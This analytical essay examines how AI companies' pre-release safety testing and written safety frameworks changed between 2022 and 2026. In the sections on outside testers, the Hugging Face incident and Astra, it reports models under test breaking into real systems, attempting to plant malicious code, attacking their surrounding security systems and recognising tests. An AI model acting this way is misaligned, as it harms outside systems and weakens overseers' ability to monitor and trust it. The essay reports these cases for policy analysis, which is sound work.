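The strongest evidence of a decline is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models. They said the tests were less thorough and that there was less time and money to reduce the risks testers found, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. One current tester called the schedule reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

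The sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. By then OpenAI was also competing with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had run an important kind of safety test only on its older, less capable models. OpenAI had committed to building specialised versions of its models to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. In these tests, testers fine-tune a model, or train it further on data chosen for the task, and see how much its dangerous abilities improve. Without this training, a model may seem harmless only because nobody has tried hard to bring those abilities out. In its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI mentioned a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o but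 gave no such result for newer models.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient, that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of Safety Systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation works well for tests that consist of standard questions, but less well for tests in which experts probe a model, notice something odd and follow it up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, gives an example. Anthropic ran automated biology tests on several versions of the model, but ran its expert red-teaming and its trials with human participants on an earlier version because they took longer.

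Sources also criticised OpenAI for testing an intermediate version of a model and releasing a later one. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the two versions were nearly identical. Anthropic compared its own earlier and later versions' scores on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. This check reduces the problem but cannot rule out a difference that only experts would notice.

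The eight sources were anonymous, and none of the reports gives a testing time for every model OpenAI released. But OpenAI defended its shorter schedule as efficient and did not claim that testers had as long as before, so it is reasonably certain that testing got shorter. It is much harder to know whether the shorter tests missed more dangers.

### Late system cards and very long ones

Within a few weeks in 2025, Google and OpenAI each released an important model without the usual safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. The late card does not mean that Google tested the model late, but customers used it for weeks before they could read about its risks. Google had also used the experimental label for Bard, another release with looser procedures. In April, OpenAI released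 GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model.

The system cards that companies do publish for their leading models have become much longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was about 60 pages. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview was 244 pages.

Some of the extra pages cover subjects other than tests for danger. About 90 assess whether Mythos Preview behaves as Anthropic intends, almost 40 discuss the model's possible welfare, and another 20 give employees' opinions of it and examples of its writing. The cybersecurity chapter is only seven pages, although Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its skill in that field. Anthropic published more on the subject in a separate technical post.

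Anthropic admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview. These had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and overestimating how reliably people could monitor it by reading its reasoning. The model also scored so highly on many of the most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so the company relied more on trends and employees' impressions. Anthropic would probably have left out these admissions if it had only wanted to advertise its carefulness.

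Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain more fully what its alignment tests could not establish. It added that finding no failures in a test does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings. The correction was useful, but readers needed it most at launch.

### When Meta published its weights

Meta took a different kind of risk by publishing its models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The developer can't take the weights back after publishing them, so testing before release matters more than it does for a chatbot that the company can correct or switch off.

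Meta became less cautious after ChatGPT, judged only by its restraint in releasing models. In early 2023, according to one Meta employee, colleagues were sharing memos that urged faster approval of AI products. Meta's plan to vet each applicant for LLaMA failed within about a week, when someone posted the weights online. In July it released Llama 2 under a licence that let most businesses use it for free, and a year later it published the weights of Llama 3.1, its most capable model at the time.

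Supporters of open weights would dispute that judgement, because outside researchers can study a model they can download far more closely than one they can only use over the internet. Meta also had a commercial motive, since it earns its money from advertising and could afford to give away the kind of model OpenAI was trying to sell.

Meta has since become less open with its models. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and in April 2026 it did not release the weights of its new model, Muse Spark. Meta may have withheld them for safety, or because it had spent billions of dollars to catch up and had less reason to give the result to its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind the decision.

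A clearer case of delay for testing came in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed an open-weights model for the second time that summer. Altman wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because nobody can pull weights back after release, Samaa TV reported. OpenAI released the model in August, four months after the complaints about o3. The company had evidently hurried o3 but was willing to delay a model when it saw that a mistake would be permanent.

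### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022

The best-known example of restraint came before ChatGPT, when Anthropic chose not to release Claude to the public. CSET, a policy-research centre at Georgetown University, used the decision as a case study in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper on how companies and governments can make their promises believable.

The paper's central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it goes back on its word. Talk is cheap, so a promise reveals more when breaking it would hurt. CSET lists four ways of creating such costs:

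- A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, for example when a company agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the company can recover them over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

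The paper classified Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company gave up revenue it could have earned. It argued that by waiting until a rival had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the passage. Toner co-wrote the paper while she sat on OpenAI's board, and her praise for a competitor led to a confrontation with Altman. She had no obvious interest in flattering Anthropic, which makes the praise more credible.

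However, the case doesn't fit CSET's definition of a costly signal well. A costly signal is supposed to hurt a sender who backs down, but Anthropic's losses came from waiting and stopped when it released Claude in March 2023. A signal also needs an audience, and few people outside the industry knew in 2022 that Claude existed. The delay is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up than of what it was trying to communicate.

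Amodei also said in February 2026 that Anthropic had made a sacrifice. He said that the company had worried about starting an arms race and that the decision was "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports his estimate that the world probably gained a few months. He was defending his own company's history, but the estimate is modest and Anthropic did lose the consumer market.

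Some doubt that the delay did even that much. In an online discussion among people who follow AI safety, one participant suggested that Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. He thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Roose's report that OpenAI executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first fits this theory, but it does not show that the rival was Anthropic.

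If the theory is right, building Claude contributed to the race even though Anthropic kept it private. Another participant replied that a private model that leaks still speeds up a race less than a public launch that excites investors and customers. That seems correct. OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT, and the leak would reduce, but not remove, the credit Anthropic deserves for holding Claude back.

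The delay also ended as soon as a competitor released its model. By Amodei's account, Anthropic reasoned that the arms race had started and that it could now release its own. Anthropic was sincere enough about the delay to lose money by it, but its willingness to wait depended on other companies waiting too.

### Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic did not release

Anthropic made a more public sacrifice on 7 April 2026, when it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Those skills help people who attack software as much as people who repair it. Anthropic therefore gave access only to about 50 partners for defensive work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*.

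Anthropic also reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting employees use it widely, the first time it had held such a review. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems. One day is not long, but Anthropic had recognised that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, while most discussions of testing consider only the danger to the public.

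Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than a delay required by a company's own rules. But this also means that the policy would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model.

Withholding Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic less than withholding Claude had. By 2026 the company had large revenues from other models, and announcing that a model is too powerful for the public also advertises its power. Anthropic could have had both safety and commercial motives, as a race to the top would require.

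Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Automated classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older model that is much weaker at such tasks. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. This let the company sell most of the model's abilities while holding back the most dangerous ones. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5's biology abilities did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models.

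The White House did not think the safeguards were enough. On 12 June it overrode Anthropic's release decision by barring foreign nationals from using either Fable 5 or Mythos 5, citing a reported method of getting round the protections. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers for a time. The company said the method had produced only minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

### Outside testers

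Government testing has clearly grown, because no government had an institute for testing frontier models when ChatGPT came out. By 2025 OpenAI was working with both the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which the institutes looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the institutes tested them again. The work led to specific fixes in products already in use.

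Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview for cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The British institute has also published findings that companies might have preferred to keep quiet, including 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. In one, a model attempted to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the 19 involved Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

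More organisations now test the models, but each may have less time to do it. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often share one connection to a model and reach its request limit before they can finish a large test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* does not say which companies imposed these conditions, so the complaints do not show that OpenAI in particular continued its 2025 practice.

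Testing is also becoming harder and more expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, was asked to build a test using serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so a model that behaves well during a week of testing may behave differently with customers. Testers would probably learn less than they did in 2023 even if they had as much time.

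Outside testers depend on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this dependence explained both the short schedules and the limited access. It also gives testers a reason to complain less, which makes the complaints that do reach journalists more significant.

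### The Hugging Face incident and the delay of Astra

Testing itself became a source of danger in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report, reports that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack and failed to act on others. Once, staff investigated an alert and decided that the test could continue. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during tests.

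More weeks of the same testing would not have prevented this, and might have given the models more chances to escape. The failure was in how OpenAI contained and monitored the models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that public release was no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to start during training. If they are right, the number of days spent testing before a launch is becoming a poorer measure of safety effort each year.

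OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion from a separate problem that month. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI noticed the failures because it had first let a limited number of employees use the model. It paused their access, built new tests and added monitoring before letting them resume.

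After the break-in, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring to cover all training and testing in which its more capable models use software tools. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. These measures took substantial computing power and time, and few customers will notice them. A race to the bottom should reduce this kind of safety effort.

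On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity skill in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed Astra's development and delayed the release to add tests and security. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over such concerns. OpenAI also told the US government, which was then working out its own process for evaluating models before release.

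OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the extra work helped. In tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI later explained the limits of these and other alignment tests in its revised system card. A model can pass because it has become safer or because it has become better at recognising when it is being tested.

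OpenAI had commercial reasons both to hurry and to wait. It was trying to regain the initiative from its rivals, as Semafor noted. But the Alabama attorney general had sent it a subpoena over the break-in, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A second incident involving a stronger model could have been ruinous, so fear of legal consequences may have been as strong a reason to wait as concern for safety.

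The slowdown was also limited. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August, but that experiments per researcher reached their highest recorded level in mid-August. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it "in the coming days". The most advanced cybersecurity functions remained restricted.

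### Comparing like with like

A small update needs less testing than a new generation of model because most of what the developer learned about the previous version still applies. Anthropic says it gave its mid-sized Sonnet 5 cybersecurity safeguards similar to those of the more capable Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A short test of Sonnet 5 would therefore be weak evidence about the company's standards. Developers also release far more updates than they did in 2022, so the average testing time per model could fall even if they tested each new generation for as long as before.

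The fairest comparison is between new generations, but the available figures measure different things.

| Model | Kind of release | Known interval | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Chatbot built on an improved older model | 13 days | Instruction to staff until launch |
| GPT-4, 2023 | New generation | 6 months | Testing before release |
| o3, 2025 | New reasoning model | Days | Time that some testers had |
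| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | New generation | 6 weeks | First wide internal use until limited release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | New generation | 27 days | Public warning about its cyber skills until launch |

GPT-4 is the only one of the five models with a figure for the whole testing period. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested Mythos Preview and Astra before the intervals in the table began, and the testers who had days to assess o3 may have had colleagues who started earlier and had longer. So the six months for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 don't show that testing has become thirty times shorter.

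The intervals suggest that companies now decide on new generations of models much faster. OpenAI's response to Astra counted as an unusual delay in 2026, although less than four weeks passed between its public warning and the launch. In 2023 it had spent six months testing GPT-4, a far less capable model. Automated tests, permanent monitoring and government institutes make up for some of the lost time, and may more than make up for it in the case of dangers that a standard test can find. They do less to replace the months in which people could use a model, notice something strange and work out what it meant.

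## Did written safety commitments become stronger or weaker?

AI companies made many more written safety commitments after ChatGPT came out, but they have since weakened some of the most demanding ones. By February 2025 all four companies had a frontier safety framework. A year later Anthropic, which had published the first, dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. OpenAI and Google had already allowed themselves to do less if their rivals did less. Companies have partly made up for this by promising to report more about their risks and, in September 2026, by agreeing to outside audits.

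### The promise to pause

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The commitments did not specify how dangerous a model would have to be for a company to stop developing or releasing it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, rested on if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) later explained. The company named abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tested its models for them. Each level of danger required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that crossed the threshold for biological weapons needed ASL-3 protections, which now include stronger security against theft and classifiers that block dangerous requests.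 If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would have to pause. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In CSET's terms, this tied the company's hands, because journalists, regulators and its own staff would have noticed if it broke the promise.

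The promise was never absolute, however. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to an "escape clause" in a footnote. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, though many readers took the pause to be binding and the company did not correct them.

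### How quickly rivals followed

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk from low to critical in four areas and release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which set "critical capability levels" at which a model would need extra protection. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to keep any high-risk model inside the company and to stop developing any model whose risk was critical. Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks by March 2026.

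In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic lists a race to the top among the aims of the original policy and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta took more than sixteen.

Governments probably deserve some of the credit for these frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including all four, promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris meeting. Anthropic had shown what a framework could look like, and the summits gave slower companies a deadline. Only OpenAI's framework came early enough to look mainly like a response to a competitor, though OpenAI had also signed the White House commitments.

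### Looser rules before version 3.0

Anthropic revised its policy three times before the 2026 rewrite. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and removed a fixed sixfold safety margin between tested models and the danger thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

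The company gave a reason for each change. It said, for example, that testing every three months had pushed staff to repeat old tests instead of improving them. It excluded insiders because it thought the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, rather than from a stolen model. Anthropic also tightened the policy in places, adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and another for models that could help state weapons programmes. But it relaxed the security rule just before the rule was due to apply.

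OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

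Google and Meta have weaker equivalents. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it warned that it might adopt the protocols only if others across the field adopted similar ones. Meta has no explicit clause, but it counts a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't meet that test.

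| Company | Framework | What rivals would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 to February 2026 | Approach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards and press for regulation |
| Google | February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own |
| Meta | February 2025 | Make the same harm possible already | Treat its own model's risk as less than critical |
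| OpenAI | April 2025 | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Relax its requirements, on four conditions |
| Anthropic | Since February 2026 | Fall well behind, or show strong safeguards | Accept stricter duties than it otherwise would |

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of these. OpenAI also promised to announce any change, so outsiders should at least know when it uses the clause. But the conditions would not stop a gradual decline. If one developer released a dangerous model with almost no protection, OpenAI could relax its safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third company could then cite OpenAI to do the same. Each company would be more careful than the one it cited, but all would end up close to the least careful. Polborn's model has much the same outcome.

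The check on overall danger has a similar weakness. When a dangerous model is already available, another adds little danger, so each developer in turn can truthfully report that its own contribution is small.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The central change is a table with two columns of safeguards for each dangerous ability. The first column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, which Anthropic declines to promise to do on its own.

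The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the industry standard widens as models become more dangerous. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard as well. For a model that could help expert teams make new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers. The industry standard for such a model would probably require security that could stop state-backed thieves.

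The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour, and publish what it finds.

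Anthropic also dropped the language that implied a pause. Williams and Freund note that it weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards later but did not lower any already in place. They add that the old policy began with strict requirements, which Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless, while the new one begins with looser requirements, which Anthropic will tighten if rivals are careful or far behind. Because companies know little about one another's precautions, the starting point will often determine which safeguards Anthropic uses, although the two policies might lead to the same safeguards if companies had perfect information.

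Two new duties partly compensate. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers some models used only inside the company and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals, and will grade its own progress towards them.

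### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

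Anthropic named three other difficulties. The first was that the evidence of risk was unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but those tests did not show that the danger was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. A company that is unsure whether its models have crossed its own threshold will struggle to persuade rivals or governments to act.

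The second difficulty was an anti-regulatory political climate, in which governments prioritised competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that meeting its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies.

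These reasons are plausible, but they do not by themselves explain why the promise to pause had to be dropped. A company without rivals could respond to unclear evidence or impossible security standards by waiting. A company that waits while its rivals carry on would fall behind, so the argument about competitors is the main justification for dropping the promise.

Yet Anthropic wrote in the same policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and a careless competitor overtook it, "has not yet arisen". That sentence was still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July. Anthropic reported that it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own at a reasonable cost. It changed the policy because of what it expected to happen at higher levels of capability.

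Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down how much danger its own model added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they considered the best option. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

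Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. But a promise can be useful even if the company would probably break it, because breaking it publicly is embarrassing and may bring in regulators. They concede that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger would not cause the same alarm as a pause. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum staff or budget for the goals in its Roadmap.

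### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy lists the cases in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its rivals. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model behaves in much the same way when danger is high.

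In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make the same argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and must again delay if it can't.

Third, if a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

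None of the three covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That is the dangerous case in most of the economic models, and it also seems the most likely, since Anthropic and OpenAI are near each other at the frontier and neither can easily verify what the other does. A commitment to delay only when a company is far ahead or everyone is already careful omits the case in which delay would be hardest and might matter most.

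Anthropic narrowed the gap slightly in April 2026 by adding that it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This statement of intent leaves the decision entirely to the company.

### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and began to require public notice whenever it removed something from a report. But it reduced the group of employees guaranteed to see a fully unredacted report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

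In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" an expert team. Now the model must be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. But the weapons need only be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far more. Two weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5, having judged that the underlying model, Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold. Anthropic said it revised the wording to describe the real danger better. That may well be true, but changing the threshold just before a difficult judgement invites suspicion.

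The threshold for automated research proved harder still to define, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so progress is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the pace, a year would bring two years' worth of progress, or 81-fold (9 × 9). In July Anthropic specified that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

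The outside evaluator METR tested this judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. METR read a private version of the August report and other confidential data. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The old policy had not produced an outside check quite like this on the company's own account.

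Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, it had reported that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

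The difference could matter for Appendix A, which applies to highly capable models. The first scenario requires both that Anthropic expects to build such a model very soon and that there is clear evidence no competitor is close. That evidence would be hard to find while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength. Anthropic could therefore cross the most serious threshold in its policy without being required to delay. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards, unless it used the escape clause.

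### Race to the top or erosion?

Amodei still believes in the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that staying in the lead to influence others speeds up the whole field.

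The spread of frameworks between 2023 and 2025 supports him at least partly, as does the practice of letting outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own in the autumn of 2026, and Amodei notes that the White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry soon afterwards. The Roadmap has had some effect too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had promised to develop an internal method for getting past its biological-weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders paid for finding such flaws.

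Companies have also adopted similar exceptions. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and within six months Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made their own safeguards depend in some way on what others did. They may have reached the idea independently, since they all faced the same problem. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises, without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps of their own.

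The frameworks have still changed some decisions. Anthropic says its policy made it develop better classifiers, and OpenAI delayed Astra partly because of its Preparedness Framework. A framework matters most when executives would otherwise have gone ahead, so Astra is a better example than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold.

Overall, the companies have strengthened their promises to publish information since 2023 and weakened their promises to stop development. This is roughly what race-to-the-bottom theories predict, because publishing a report hurts a company much less than delaying a model does, and helps its competitors much less. But the first frameworks went well beyond what those theories predict, and a company that cared only about winning would have had no reason to publish the admissions in Anthropic's reports.

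### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had by then signed the 2023 commitments. They checked each company's public statements and documents against detailed criteria based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

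Because Wang and colleagues relied on public information, a zero may mean that a company had poor security or that it did not describe its security. Companies have good reasons to keep those details from people who might steal their models. The scores are therefore a better measure of how well outsiders can verify a promise than of whether the company kept it. A voluntary commitment that outsiders can't verify still has a serious weakness, because they can't hold the company to it.

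The AI Safety Index is broader and grades companies on their policies, testing, governance and other practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gathers the evidence, and a panel of independent experts assigns the grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
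|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All four companies' grades improved over the year, so they do not suggest a general collapse. But the indicators changed between editions, which may explain part of the improvement. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Companies scored worst on this kind of safety, which they will need if they succeed in building such AI, and best on the kinds they already practise. The grades in the table predate version 3.0.

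### The White House accord and a joint standards body

Six companies signed a new voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. President Trump and the signatories called the accord "morally binding". It asks for four layers of protection: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Free Press Journal, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms less favorably, as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

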